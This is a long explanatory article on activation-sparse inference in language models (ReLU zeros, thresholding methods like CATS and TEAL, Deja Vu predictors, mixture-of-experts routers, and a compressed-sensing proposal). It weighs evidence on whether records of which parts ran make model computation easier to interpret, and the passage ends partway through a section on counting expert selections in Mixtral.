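# Does activation-sparse inference make a language model's computation easier to inspect?

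## How sparse inference decides which parts of a model run

Activation-sparse inference is a family of methods for running only some parts of a large language model on a given piece of text. The parts that run change with the text, whereas pruning deletes parts once and uses the same smaller model for every later input. The aim is to save time, memory and electricity. These methods also produce a list of the parts that ran, and researchers disagree about whether such lists make a model's computation easier to inspect. The answer depends largely on how a method chooses which parts to run, because "this part did not run" means different things in different systems.

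### Layers, heads, channels and experts

Most current language models are transformers or close relatives of them. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each one. In gpt-oss-20b, a model with downloadable weights, this vector has 2,880 entries, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The vector passes through a stack of layers, 24 in this model. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, and the model uses the resulting sum to compute probabilities for the next token.

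One half of each layer, called attention, moves information between token positions. It consists of parallel units called heads, 64 per layer in gpt-oss-20b. Each head stores two short vectors for every token, a key and a value. It compares the current token with the keys of earlier tokens, turns the matches into weights, and adds a weighted mixture of the corresponding values to the current token's stream.

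The feed-forward half works on each token separately. In the gated design that most recent models share, it computes

FFN(x) = W_d ((W_u x) ⊙ σ(W_g x))

where x is the token's vector, the three W's are matrices of learned weights, σ is a simple curve called the activation function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The formula is easier to follow one channel at a time. A channel, also called a neuron, is one hidden unit of this layer. Channel i produces a single number a_i, the product of its "gate" value and its "up" value, and the layer's output is the sum of a_i · d_i over all channels, where d_i is a fixed vector belonging to channel i. If a_i is exactly zero, channel i adds nothing.

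Many large models replace the single feed-forward network with a mixture of experts. This is a set of feed-forward networks, and only a few of them run for each token. A "block" is a larger piece of the model, usually a whole layer or one of its halves.

Training does not force a channel to represent only one concept. A channel is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts and monosemantic if it responds to one. A common explanation for polysemantic channels is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has units, so the concepts have to share units. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to separate these concepts. An SAE is a second network, trained separately to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. To find out how a part of the model affects the output, researchers use ablation, which means removing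 the part's output, or replacing it with something neutral, and seeing what changes.

In *Compressed-Sensing-Guided, Inference-Aware Structured Reduction for Large Language Models*, Kiruluta (2026) numbers the parts of a model from 1 to G, where a part may be a block, a head or a group of channels. The vector s_t has a 1 for each part that runs at step t of generating text and a 0 for each part that is skipped. This vector, or equivalently the set of parts marked 1, is called the support. Skipping a part amounts to ablating it without checking the effect, unless its output would have been zero anyway.

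### Skipping a head and shortening its view

Sparse attention saves computation in a different way. Each head still runs, but it attends to fewer past tokens. In gpt-oss, every second layer restricts its heads to a window of 128 tokens. *Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an architecture built at Google that limits attention to at most 256 past tokens, chosen afresh for each token. *RedKnot* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sorts the heads of existing models in advance. Between 12% and 15% of them keep access to the full text, while the rest use a window of recent tokens.

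In a support vector over heads, all of these heads get a 1. A record of sparse attention would have to list pairs of heads and past tokens, so it would grow with the length of the text. One system can also combine the two kinds of saving. RedKnot runs the feed-forward layers only for the tokens that received the most attention, so those layers get a 0 for the remaining tokens.

The reverse mismatch occurs when a head runs, and so counts as a 1, but adds almost nothing. This can happen in gpt-oss because each head has a learned offset that lets it put almost no weight on any token.

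### Exact zeros

The oldest source of sparsity in these networks is the activation function. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. With ReLU as the gate, any channel whose gate input is negative has a_i equal to exactly 0, so skipping that channel leaves the layer's output unchanged.

Language model designers then moved from ReLU to smoother curves, chiefly GELU and SiLU (also called Swish), because these give finer control over how strongly a neuron responds, as the survey *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) explains. Where ReLU returns zero, the smooth curves return small negative numbers, so the exact zeros disappeared. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) reviews three ways designers have since brought some of them back: returning to plain ReLU, with little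 loss in performance; using squared ReLU; and using dReLU, which applies ReLU to both the gate and the up value.

*BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that 92.7% of the feed-forward activations in Nemotron-H-8B, a model with squared ReLU, were exactly zero. The share varied little between batches of text, and the lowest of 256 batches was 91.8%. The work aimed to save memory during training, and its software still performs the full layer's multiplications. A list of active channels can therefore exist even when no computation has been skipped.

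Training can increase sparsity much further. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 2 billion parameters with ReLU gates and an L1 penalty, a term in the training objective that grows with the total size of the model's activations. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model has 5,632 channels per layer. Without the penalty, an average of 911 were active for a token. With the recommended penalty, the average fell below 30, while mean accuracy on seven benchmarks went from 46.4% to 46.2%. Within a layer, the token with the most active channels often has more than ten times the mean, and the first few tokens of a text activate far more channels than later ones.

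A designer can also fix the number of active channels directly with a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. In the Spark Transformer, each layer computes a rough score for every channel from about half of the token's vector, keeps roughly the top 8%, and finishes the calculation only for those. The model was trained with this rule from the start, so the zeros are part of the model rather than an approximation to a fuller version of it. A top-k zero differs slightly from a ReLU zero because the discarded score was usually not zero, and a larger k would have kept the channel.

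### Small values dropped by a threshold

Most existing models were trained with smooth activation functions, so they need another way to determine the support. One option is to treat small activations as zero. *CATS* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) starts with a target, say 50% zeros. It runs the model on 500 text samples, collects the absolute values of the gate outputs in each layer, and sets that layer's cutoff so that half of the values fall below it. During inference, it zeroes any channel whose gate output has an absolute value below the cutoff, and the software skips the rest of that channel's work.

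A zero of this kind means that someone judged the part small enough to leave out. How safe that judgment is depends on the share of values an engineer chooses to cut. Mistral-7B averaged 69.9% on eight benchmarks uncut, 68.9% with half the gate values cut, 67.1% with 70% cut, and 43.7% with 90% cut. All four versions have the same weights, but they would produce four different lists for the same token, because the length of a thresholded list depends on the engineer's setting.

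*Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2024) introduced TEAL, which applies cutoffs throughout the model. Each layer contains seven weight matrices, four for attention and three for the feed-forward half, and TEAL zeroes the small entries of the vector that enters each matrix. Those entries correspond to channels only at the last feed-forward matrix. Elsewhere they are coordinates of the residual stream or parts of the heads' outputs, and a zero there does not correspond to any one head. TEAL reaches 40% to 50% zeros across the model with modest damage. For Llama-3-8B, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.87 to 6.21 at 40%, 6.67 at 50% and 9.06 at 65%. Liu and colleagues note that any rule based on size can zero a small activation that has a large effect because the weights it multiplies are large, but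 they found that the rule worked well anyway.

Later methods distribute the zeros differently. *ActTail* (2026) replaces uniform cutoffs with an uneven allocation, derived from a statistical theory of weight matrices, to account for differences in importance between components. Two thresholding methods with the same overall percentage of zeros can leave different lists of nonzero activations for the same prompt.

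The broadest measurement of sparsity in models without ReLU comes from Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*. They tested 13 sizes of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen2.5. In each activation vector, they kept the largest entries until these made up a set fraction of the vector's total absolute size, and zeroed the rest. They define critical sparsity as the highest share of zeros at which a model keeps at least 99% of its accuracy. For the channel values a_i, it ranged from 44% in Llama-3.2-1B to 74% in Gemma3-27B, and reached 84% in the instruction-tuned Gemma3-27B. For gate outputs it was lower, between 17% and 53% in the base models. Larger models generally tolerated more zeros, and critical sparsity varied widely from task to task.

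The 74% figure for Gemma 3 is the share of channels that can be silenced with little loss on a set of benchmarks, whereas 92% sparsity in a ReLU model means that 92% of the channels did nothing. *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower tolerance, with large accuracy losses in Llama-3-8B and Phi-2 after silencing the neurons with the smallest outputs, even when these were fewer than 20% of the total. For the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, Szatkowski and colleagues put the critical sparsity of the channel values at 52%. The selection rule does not obviously explain the gap, because Szatkowski and colleagues got nearly the same curves when they kept a fixed number of channels. The higher numbers look more reliable, because two other groups found them across several model families, while Song and colleagues used a single benchmark.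 Song and colleagues propose selecting neurons by their estimated effect on the model's output instead of by the size of the neurons' own outputs, which raises the separate question of whether a part that ran also mattered.

### Predicted supports

A drawback of thresholding is that the software must compute at least part of a channel before it can decide to skip the rest. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to predict the support beforehand with an influential system called *Deja Vu*. They first checked that small supports existed. They ran OPT-175B, an older model with ReLU activations, on an input and noted which heads and channels produced large outputs, then ran the same input again with only those parts switched on. The predictions were much the same with about 80% of heads and 95% of channels switched off.

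Deja Vu trained a small two-layer network for each attention and feed-forward block, using 500 random samples of web text, to predict which parts would be active. The prediction for a layer could start early, from the input to the previous layer, because the residual stream changes slowly. In OPT-175B, the vectors at neighbouring layers point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The predictors for channels were right more than 99% of the time in early layers and about 93% in late ones. These figures overstate how well the predictors work if they count every channel equally, since with 95% of channels inactive, always guessing "inactive" would be right 95% of the time. Better evidence is that the whole system lost no accuracy on its test tasks until it skipped 75% of the model.

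A zero from Deja Vu means that a small network predicted the part's output would be small. If the prediction is wrong, the model runs without a part it would have used. Marking a part as active when its output is small does little harm, so the system can do this on purpose. The TEAL paper gives an example in which Deja Vu's predictor marks 20% of entries as active when only 5% are. So a 1 on the list does not show that the part contributed anything.

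A head skipped for one token stores no key or value for that token, and later tokens may need them. Skipping channels doesn't cause this problem. Deja Vu keeps a copy of the skipped token's vector and computes the missing key and value when the head next runs. Some of the skipped work may therefore happen a few tokens later, which a simple list of zeros and ones doesn't show.

Like methods that use a trained predictor, Kiruluta's proposed method estimates which parts of the model will be active before running them. It makes this estimate from a few random measurements, using a sparse-recovery calculation rather than a trained predictor.

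### Routers

A mixture-of-experts model is designed to run only some of its experts for each token. A small learned function, the router, computes a score for each expert from the token's vector. In gpt-oss-20b, each layer has 32 experts and runs the four with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, using weights that depend only on those four scores. The other 28 experts contribute exactly zero. These zeros don't approximate the outputs of a fuller model, because the network never ran all its experts at once in training. They also don't show what the skipped experts would have added.

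The list is exact but coarse. Each expert is a complete feed-forward network, and in gpt-oss all the channels inside a chosen expert take part because its gates use a smooth activation function. All the attention heads run too. Some designs include a shared expert that runs for every token, so knowing that it ran is no more help in distinguishing one token from another than knowing that part of a dense model ran. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes models with 128 experts per layer, eight active and none shared. The newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B runs eight of 256 plus a shared one, according to *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026). Only every fourth layer in that model uses standard attention. The others carry forward a compact summary of the text so far, so a list of attention heads would omit them.

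### Supports for a token, a prompt or a batch

A support can belong to a single token or to a whole prompt. One way to get a per-prompt support is to choose a set of parts at the start and keep it fixed while the model answers. Another is to take the union of the per-token supports, so that a part counts as active if it ran for any token. Kiruluta's scheme also allows options between per-token and per-prompt supports, such as updating the support every few tokens or whenever the estimate becomes too uncertain.

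The share of a layer's channels that count as active depends heavily on how much text is considered. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a six-layer model with 32,768 channels per layer and counted active channels over different spans of text. A single token activated between 3% and 7% of a layer's channels. Over a sequence of 512 tokens, between 12% and 72% of channels were active at least once, depending on the layer. In the last layer, the share rose from 3% for a token to 58% for a sequence and 96% for a batch of 16 sequences, so a list of the channels used by the whole batch would include nearly all of them.

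The first layer behaved in the opposite way. It used 4% of its channels per token and only 13% over the batch, because training had switched most of the others off. Those channels were inactive on every token the researchers sampled, so their zeros give no information about the prompt. A reader needs to know which parts are ever active before treating a part's absence from a list of active parts as informative.

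Servers usually process several requests together. To keep the arithmetic fast, Deja Vu runs every part of the model that at least one request in the batch needs. The number of these parts grows more slowly than the number of requests, which helps speed. But a log of the parts that ran while the server processed one user's request would include some that ran only because of another user's text.

### The size of the record

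A full record of which parts ran takes one bit per part for each token. A model with 32 layers, each with 32 heads and 11,008 channels, has 32 × (32 + 11,008) = 353,280 parts. Its record therefore takes about 44 kB per token, the size of around 7,000 words of plain English text. The record for a thousand-token answer takes 44 MB.

Expert models need far less storage, because one records which set of experts ran in each layer. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts from 32, so identifying one set takes log₂ 35,960 ≈ 15.1 bits. Over 24 layers, this comes to about 363 bits per token.

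| Model | Parts on record | Possible sets per layer | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-layer model, no experts | 32 heads and 11,008 channels per layer | 2^11,040 | 353,280 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 experts, 24 layers | 35,960 | about 363 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 of 128 experts, 36 layers | 10.7 million | about 840 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 experts, 48 layers | 1.4 trillion | about 1,940 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 8 of 256 experts, 40 layers | 410 trillion | about 1,940 |

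The small numbers are the result of coarse parts. Each expert in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B holds 512 channels, and the record treats them as one.

Compression also shortens the channel record, though not to the same degree. If a fraction ρ of the channels is zero, and each channel is on or off independently of the others, the shortest possible code needs −ρ log₂ ρ − (1−ρ) log₂ (1−ρ) bits per channel, which Zhu and colleagues call the support entropy. At Nemotron-H's sparsity of 92.7%, this is 0.38 bits. The 32-layer model would need about 133,000 bits, or 17 kB, per token at that sparsity. Real channels tend to switch on together, which lowers the figure further. At the extreme sparsity that Cetin and colleagues obtained, identifying 30 active channels out of 5,632 takes roughly 270 bits per layer, less than a twentieth of the uncompressed list.

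None of these records includes the sizes of the activations. To rebuild a layer's activations, BitSparse has to store the values of the active channels alongside its one-bit mask. The records are a complete log of what ran, but nobody can read them in that form, so an analyst has to summarise them, and each summary loses information. Counting how often each part ran loses which parts ran together, and combining all the parts that ran during a prompt into one set loses the order in which they ran.

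## The case that a record of active parts makes a model inspectable

In a paper proposing a way to speed up language models, Kiruluta argues that these records are useful and lists interpretability as an added benefit. The argument depends partly on how the method finds the support, the set of active parts, because Kiruluta thinks solving for this set gives it a firmer basis than a learned gate can.

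### Solving for the support

Compressed sensing is a signal-processing technique that reconstructs a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. Kiruluta applies it to the G parts of a language model, assuming that the model needs only a few of them at any one step.

The method starts with a calibration stage, in which engineers run the full model on representative prompts, record which parts it uses, and build a matrix Ψ, called the dictionary, with one column for each part. Each column describes the pattern that appears in a set of D features when that part is active. These features might include short summaries of the hidden state, rough scores for the attention heads, or statistics from the stored keys and values. They must take much less computation than a full pass through the model, or the method would save nothing.

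At each step of generating text, the system collects the current values of the D features and multiplies them by a random matrix A, which has D columns and m rows. This gives m measurements, each a random mixture of all the features. If the dictionary describes the features well, the measurements satisfy

z = AΨα + ε

where z holds the m measurements, ε is noise, and α is an unknown list of G numbers, one for each part. An entry of α is nonzero if the corresponding part is active.

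Suppose that only part 7 is active. Apart from noise, z is then a multiple of column 7 of the matrix AΨ, and the system can identify the part by checking which column lines up with z. If several parts are active, z is a weighted sum of several columns. With fewer measurements than parts, many different lists would fit, so the system looks for one with few nonzero entries. It does this by finding the α that minimises

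½‖z − AΨα‖² + λ‖α‖₁,ₛ + Ω_hw(α) + Ω_temp(α, α_prev)

The first term measures how badly a candidate α fits the measurements. The second is a penalty that grows with the size of α's entries, which drives most of them to zero. λ sets the strength of this penalty, and the subscript s indicates that it can treat related parts as a group. Ω_hw penalises combinations of parts that the hardware cannot run efficiently, and Ω_temp penalises changes from α_prev, the solution for the previous token.

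The system runs only the parts whose entries exceed a cutoff. If confidence in the solution is low, it can run a larger set instead. It also takes more measurements when the model's prediction of the previous token was uncertain, as measured by how widely its probabilities were spread over the vocabulary.

An analyst reading the resulting list should account for the two Ω terms. With these terms, a part can appear on the list because the hardware runs it together with another part, or because it ran for the previous token.

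### What Kiruluta claims for the list

Kiruluta argues that because the recovered support is explicit, one can look up which heads, channels or blocks are active for a given prompt or token. The paper calls this a "capability-localized view of model computation" and suggests that it may help with debugging, finding which parts specialise in what, and planning hardware. Kiruluta adds that compressed sensing ties the active pathways to supports that a solver can provably recover, under assumptions that may hold only approximately, rather than only to "opaque learned gates".

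A capability-localised view depends on different tasks using different parts of a model. Kiruluta suggests that a coding prompt, for example, may use different heads and channels from a prompt asking for a summary or mathematical reasoning. The active parts may also change during an answer, with heads that parse the prompt mattering early and parts that complete the syntax mattering later. If tasks do differ in this way, an engineer could collect the lists of active parts for many coding prompts, remove the parts that also appear for other tasks, and be left with candidates for the parts that support coding.

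Kiruluta has not tested the interpretability claim, which appears in a section on expected advantages, and the paper reports no measurements of its own. Its performance table lists speeds of 1.55 to 2 times that of the full model, with 35% to 50% of the parts running, but labels every entry except the full-model baseline as an estimate.

The planned experiments would test part of the claim by checking how much the supports for different prompts overlap and whether prompts from the same kind of task have similar supports. However, the four results Kiruluta wants them to establish all concern efficiency, and none of the experiments would test whether engineers find faults faster with the lists than without them. For now, the evidence has to come from other systems that produce similar lists.

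### Earlier lists

Researchers were recording the active parts of image networks before large language models became common. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) describes a method by Wang and colleagues that attaches an adjustable gate to every channel. For a single image, the method tunes the gates so that most are close to zero but the network still makes the same prediction. The channels whose gates stay open form the image's "critical data routing path", and an analyst can then try to work out what each one responds to. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) mentions debugging as one purpose of such work. It examines whether very sparse paths like these capture the image's important features, and proposes choosing neurons by their contribution to the output instead.

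Wang and colleagues' method needs a separate optimisation for every image, but a network that selects its own parts produces the list of active parts as it runs. In *Modular Networks*, Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018) trained networks to choose among modules for each input in image recognition and language modelling. They reported that the modules specialised in interpretable contexts.

*Mixture of Attention Heads* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) applied this kind of selection to attention. Its router computes a probability for each head from the token's vector, runs the k most probable heads, and sums their outputs, weighted by those probabilities. The heads share one set of keys and values, so later tokens can still attend to a token whichever heads it skipped. A translation model that ran 16 of its 32 heads per token scored 29.4 on English to German in BLEU, a measure of overlap with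 human translations. The original large Transformer scored 28.4 and needed about 70% more computation.

Zhang and colleagues also suggested that the selection of heads offers a new perspective on interpretability. To see what each head specialised in, they compared how often it was selected for a given word with how often that would happen by chance. In the first layer of the encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence, one head's most typical words included the place names Kaliningrad and Freiburg. Another head's included people's names, such as Marx and Socrates, and a third's included adverbs, such as "likely" and "heavily". They found it hard to see clear patterns in the other encoder layers.

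Patterns like these are easiest to find in the first layer, because its router receives each word before attention has mixed in any context. The associations are also weaker than they look in the word lists. Each token activates only half of the heads, so even a word that always selects a typical head does so only about twice as often as an average word. *MoH*, by Jin, Zhu and colleagues, later also let each token select its heads, mainly for efficiency.

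Song and colleagues produced comparable lists for Phi-2, an existing model with 32 heads and 10,240 channels per layer. The supplement to their paper on attribution-based sparse activation maps the heads and channels switched off for the words "You", "will" and "grow". They scored each part by multiplying its output by a gradient. The score estimates how much the log-probability of the next token would change if the part were switched off. They added a correction because switching off one part changes the scores of parts in later layers. For these maps, they kept the highest-scoring half of each layer.

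The maps differ from word to word, and Song and colleagues conclude that different tokens activate different heads and channels. A fixed selection could not suit every token, so they argue for choosing the parts at run time. The maps have an advantage over most activity records for inspection, because they show a part as active only if the method estimates that it affects the output. But three words from one sentence are too few to show whether the differences reflect the words' meanings, positions or context.

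Switching off half the parts also changes the model the maps describe. On TruthfulQA, a question-answering benchmark, Phi-2's BLEU score fell from 33.9 to 29.6 at this setting. In one example from the supplement, the model answered a question about eating watermelon seeds with only a full stop.

*Conditional computation in neural networks*, a 2024 review by Scardapane, Baiocchi and colleagues, makes the more general claim that plotting which parts a network selects "almost always" gives valuable insights into its predictions. Such plots can show, for example, which tokens went to each expert and how many experts ran for each token. The review argues that engineers increasingly treat networks like software and need to debug them quickly, so a visible record of internal decisions could help them decide which modules to keep or ignore. It also acknowledges that the field has no principled benchmarks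 for analysing these plots, and that examining thousands of parts by hand takes a long time. Without a benchmark, the person looking at a plot has to judge whether an insight is valuable.

### What the record rules out

Any software that skips parts of a model has to select which parts to run, so recording the selection requires little beyond storage. An SAE, by contrast, requires training a second network, which reproduces the original activations only approximately. The activity record also covers every part that the software can skip, so an analyst doesn't have to choose in advance where to look.

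The record may be most useful for ruling parts out. A channel whose activation is exactly zero made no direct contribution to the output for that token. *Memorization Capacity of Neural Networks with Conditional Computation* (2023) shows that a version of a whole network that processes only the active neurons can reproduce the full network's outputs exactly.

A record of active parts can exclude most of a model from an investigation. In the ReLU model that Cetin and colleagues trained with a sparsity penalty, an engineer investigating a wrong token could typically rule out more than 99% of the channels as direct contributors at that position. In gpt-oss-20b, the engineer could rule out 28 of the 32 experts in each layer.

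An engineer can use the sparse system's list of active channels to draw conclusions about the full model only if the skipped channels' outputs are exactly zero. When CATS skips a channel with a small output, that channel doesn't affect the sparse system's answer, but it might still have affected the full model's answer. An engineer who used the list to debug the full model could therefore rule out a channel that contributed to the error.

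Even if a channel is exactly zero for the current token, it may have been active for an earlier one, and attention can carry that effect forward. To rule out a channel's influence, the engineer would have to check that it was off for every token so far. Few channels may pass this test in a long text, since more than half of those in the last layer of Wild and Anderson's model were active at least once over 512 tokens.

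Skipping a part can also cause a mistake, for example if the router fails to choose an expert that would have supplied the right answer. The record at least shows that the expert did not run, and the engineer can test the explanation by forcing that expert to run.

An engineer who has ruled out the inactive parts would still need to find which of the active ones matter. Recent work suggests that this search could be manageable. In *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, Knittel and Pfister (2026) studied how much of the earlier network a single channel depends on. They kept a small subset of the earlier channels and attention outputs, replaced the rest with their average values, and found that the channel's activation stayed close to its original value. Even fewer inputs mattered once they accounted for the many earlier channels that were inactive.

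*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 channels were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. Another task gave the model a city and required it to find the state, then the state's capital. Small sets of channels handled individual steps, such as finding the state, and altering them changed the model's output. This supports treating channels as a reasonable unit to list. Experts are a coarser unit, and *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that short descriptions fit most of them well, especially in models that run a smaller share of their experts.

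Knittel and Pfister used attribution methods to find the important channels, as did Arora and colleagues, rather than relying on activity alone. These methods estimate how much one part influences another part or the output. On this evidence, an activity record could shorten the search, but an engineer would need a second method to identify the important channels.

### The pattern as a description of the computation

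For networks made only of linear layers and plain ReLU functions, there is a stronger argument. In these networks, the list of active channels determines the exact formula that the network applies to its input. A plain ReLU layer, without the separate gate found in newer models, computes

W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b)

where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and b is a list of constants. Let S be a matrix with the activity record along its diagonal, a 1 for each active channel and a 0 for each inactive one, and zeros everywhere else. For every input with that record, the layer's output equals

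W₂S(W₁x + b)

The formula no longer contains the ReLU and is now a linear function of x plus a constant. The same holds for a stack of such layers, so the record for the whole network selects one formula of this kind.

*Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) used these on/off patterns to interpret and diagnose networks. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) calls a network "highly interpretable" for inputs that share a pattern, because a single linear transformation then describes how each output depends on the input.

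In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) developed this into a theory of what networks represent. Inputs that share a record form a polytope, a region with flat sides, and the record identifies both the region and the path through the network. Crossing into a neighbouring region switches a single channel on or off, so neighbouring regions usually apply similar formulas. Black and colleagues therefore expected inputs with similar records to have similar meanings.

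One test of this idea used GPT-2 small, an early language model. For each token, the test recorded only whether each channel's input was above or below its threshold, then grouped tokens whose records differed in few places. One group in an early layer contained "http" and "https", and one in a later layer contained different terms for patients in medical trials.

This is evidence that a list of which channels are on can carry meaning. As Black and colleagues point out, such a list still holds much of the information about the size of the activations, because each on/off record confines them to a small region. They give examples of the groups but no success rate. They also found the meaning by comparing the records of many tokens and reading the text they came from, which is different from understanding a single record.

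The exact result carries over only partly to current language models. Attention is not piecewise linear. In a gated feed-forward layer with ReLU, each active channel multiplies two values that both depend on x, so the formula given by the record is quadratic, not linear. With a smooth activation function, the formula is no longer exact, although Black and colleagues suggest that a softer version of their approach could apply.

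The number of possible regions also grows exponentially with the number of channels, so an analyst has to study groups of records instead of individual formulas. Black and colleagues were unsure whether the gains justify this added complexity, and had not found a way to use the regions to break a network's computation into features a person could understand separately.

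## The case that a record of active parts explains little

A record of active parts lists which parts ran, but someone still has to find out what those parts did. Black and colleagues, for example, could say what a group of activity records had in common only after reading the text that produced them.

A record of active parts can correctly show where a computation happens and still suggest the wrong explanation for it. *OpenMoE* (2024) describes an early open mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts. Its router favoured expert 21 for most code and mathematics. The tokens that most often went to this expert included "=", "and" and the line break, and *OpenMoE* concludes that the router favoured it for code and mathematics because they contain more of these tokens. An engineer who had only the record of active experts might conclude instead that expert 21 handles formal reasoning.

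A part that serves many purposes is also a weak clue to what the model was doing. The clue's strength is how often the part runs on one kind of text divided by how often it runs on all text. Suppose an expert runs for 13% of code tokens and 12.5% of tokens overall. The ratio is 1.04, so a reader who gave a token a 20% chance of coming from code should raise that to 20.8% after seeing the expert in the record. A polysemantic channel can have a high ratio for several unrelated topics, so its presence in the record doesn't show which of them came up.

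The full list of active parts may be more informative than any single entry, because many weak clues can add up, but the number of possible lists can be too large to study. Mixtral 8x7B, a model from December 2023, runs 2 of 8 experts in each layer, which allows 28 sets, few enough for an analyst to study one by one. OLMoE-1B-7B, released the following year, runs 8 of 64, which allows 4,426,165,368. A sample of ten million tokens could contain at most about 0.2% of these sets. So although only an eighth of the experts run for each token, nobody could work out what each combination means by looking at examples of it.

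A list of active experts would be easier to interpret if experts ran in a few fixed groups. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) checked how often pairs of experts in a layer ran together and found only a few strong pairings. A classifier trained on whole lists might still pick up patterns, but it would only guess the topic of the text and wouldn't describe the computation.

### A test with sparse attention

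Researchers had earlier hoped that sparsity would make attention easier to interpret, too. Attention weights were a popular way to explain text classifiers because designers could show users the words with the highest weights. Some designers made the weights sparse so that only a few words would have nonzero weights. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested whether this improved the explanations.

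They used three tasks with two possible answers each. In IMDb and SST, the model decides whether a text is positive or negative, and in 20News it decides which of two topics the text belongs to. The training sets ranged from 1,426 to 25,000 texts. For each task they trained two kinds of small model. One was a bidirectional LSTM, an older design that reads the text word by word in both directions. The other was a transformer with two layers and one head. Both turn the text into one internal vector per position, and attention sets how much each vector counts towards the answer.

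Softmax, the standard function for computing attention weights, gives every position a weight above zero. To get sparse weights, Meister and colleagues replaced it with sparsemax, which finds the set of non-negative weights summing to one that is closest to the raw scores. For raw scores of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.1, softmax gives weights of 0.54, 0.33 and 0.13, while sparsemax gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. They also used sparsegen, a variant whose setting λ controls how many weights become zero.

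But attention weights apply to internal vectors, each of which mixes information from many words. Meister and colleagues measured this mixing with gradients, which estimate how much a small change to each word would change a given vector. They scored the result from 0, where a single word has all the influence, to 1, where all words have equal influence. The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93, and sparsemax changed them only modestly. A high weight on the fifth position therefore didn't show that the fifth word mattered.

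They then compared the attention weights with estimates of how much each word and each internal vector affected the model's answer. The table gives the rank correlations for the gradient-based estimates. A correlation of 1 means that both measures put the items in the same order.

| Model and task | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | Internal vectors, softmax | Internal vectors, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
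| LSTM, IMDb | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, 20News | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, 20News | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Sparsity generally strengthened the link between attention and the important internal vectors, but in four of the six cases it weakened the link with the important words. On IMDb, the correlation with the words fell as Meister and colleagues raised λ. They concluded that sparsity may make attention a less plausible explanation of a model's behaviour.

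Their explanation is that a model pushed to use few positions may move information between its internal vectors. This fits one of their experiments, in which they forced the LSTM to use attention weights very different from its original ones. Accuracy on IMDb fell from 90% to 76% when they kept the rest of the model fixed, but stayed at 90% when they trained a new model under the same constraint, presumably because the new model had arranged its information to suit the imposed weights.

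The evidence that sparsity failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. When Meister and colleagues measured importance by deleting one word at a time, sparsemax lowered the correlation in three cases and raised it in three. They write that influence spreads over more words as sparsity rises, but the correlations they report for this are negative, which would mean the opposite. They also cite a 2020 study by Treviso and Martins in which sparse attention made explanations more useful.

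Heads and channels are internal parts, so the results for internal vectors are the closer comparison, and in those results sparsity mostly helped. Some of that improvement follows from arithmetic, because a vector with zero weight drops out of the average that attention computes, just as a channel at exactly zero adds nothing to its layer's output. The study therefore doesn't undermine the argument that activity records can rule parts out. But it doesn't show that the remaining channels of a large model matter, because the vectors in these small classifiers were close to the final answer, whereas a channel in an early layer can affect the answer only through many later layers.

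The lesson about mixing does carry over. Selecting three internal vectors doesn't isolate three words if every vector holds information about many words, and a list of thirty active channels likewise doesn't isolate thirty concepts if every channel responds to several. A network limited to fewer channels might also encode more in each one, though Meister and colleagues did not test that.

### Counting the experts that run

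Mixture-of-experts models allow a more direct test, because researchers can log and count the router's choices. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) examined whether some experts in Mixtral 8x7B had specialised in subjects such as mathematics or biology. They counted selections in the first layer, a middle layer and the last layer on parts of the Pile, a large collection of text grouped by source. The router selected experts in very similar proportions for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. The proportions differed slightly only for a set of artificially generated mathematics problems.

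The patterns that did appear in the choice of experts followed the form of the text. The word "self" in Python code and the word "Question" in English each often went to a single expert, even though each spans several tokens. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share experts. In the middle layer, consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert 24% to 28% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

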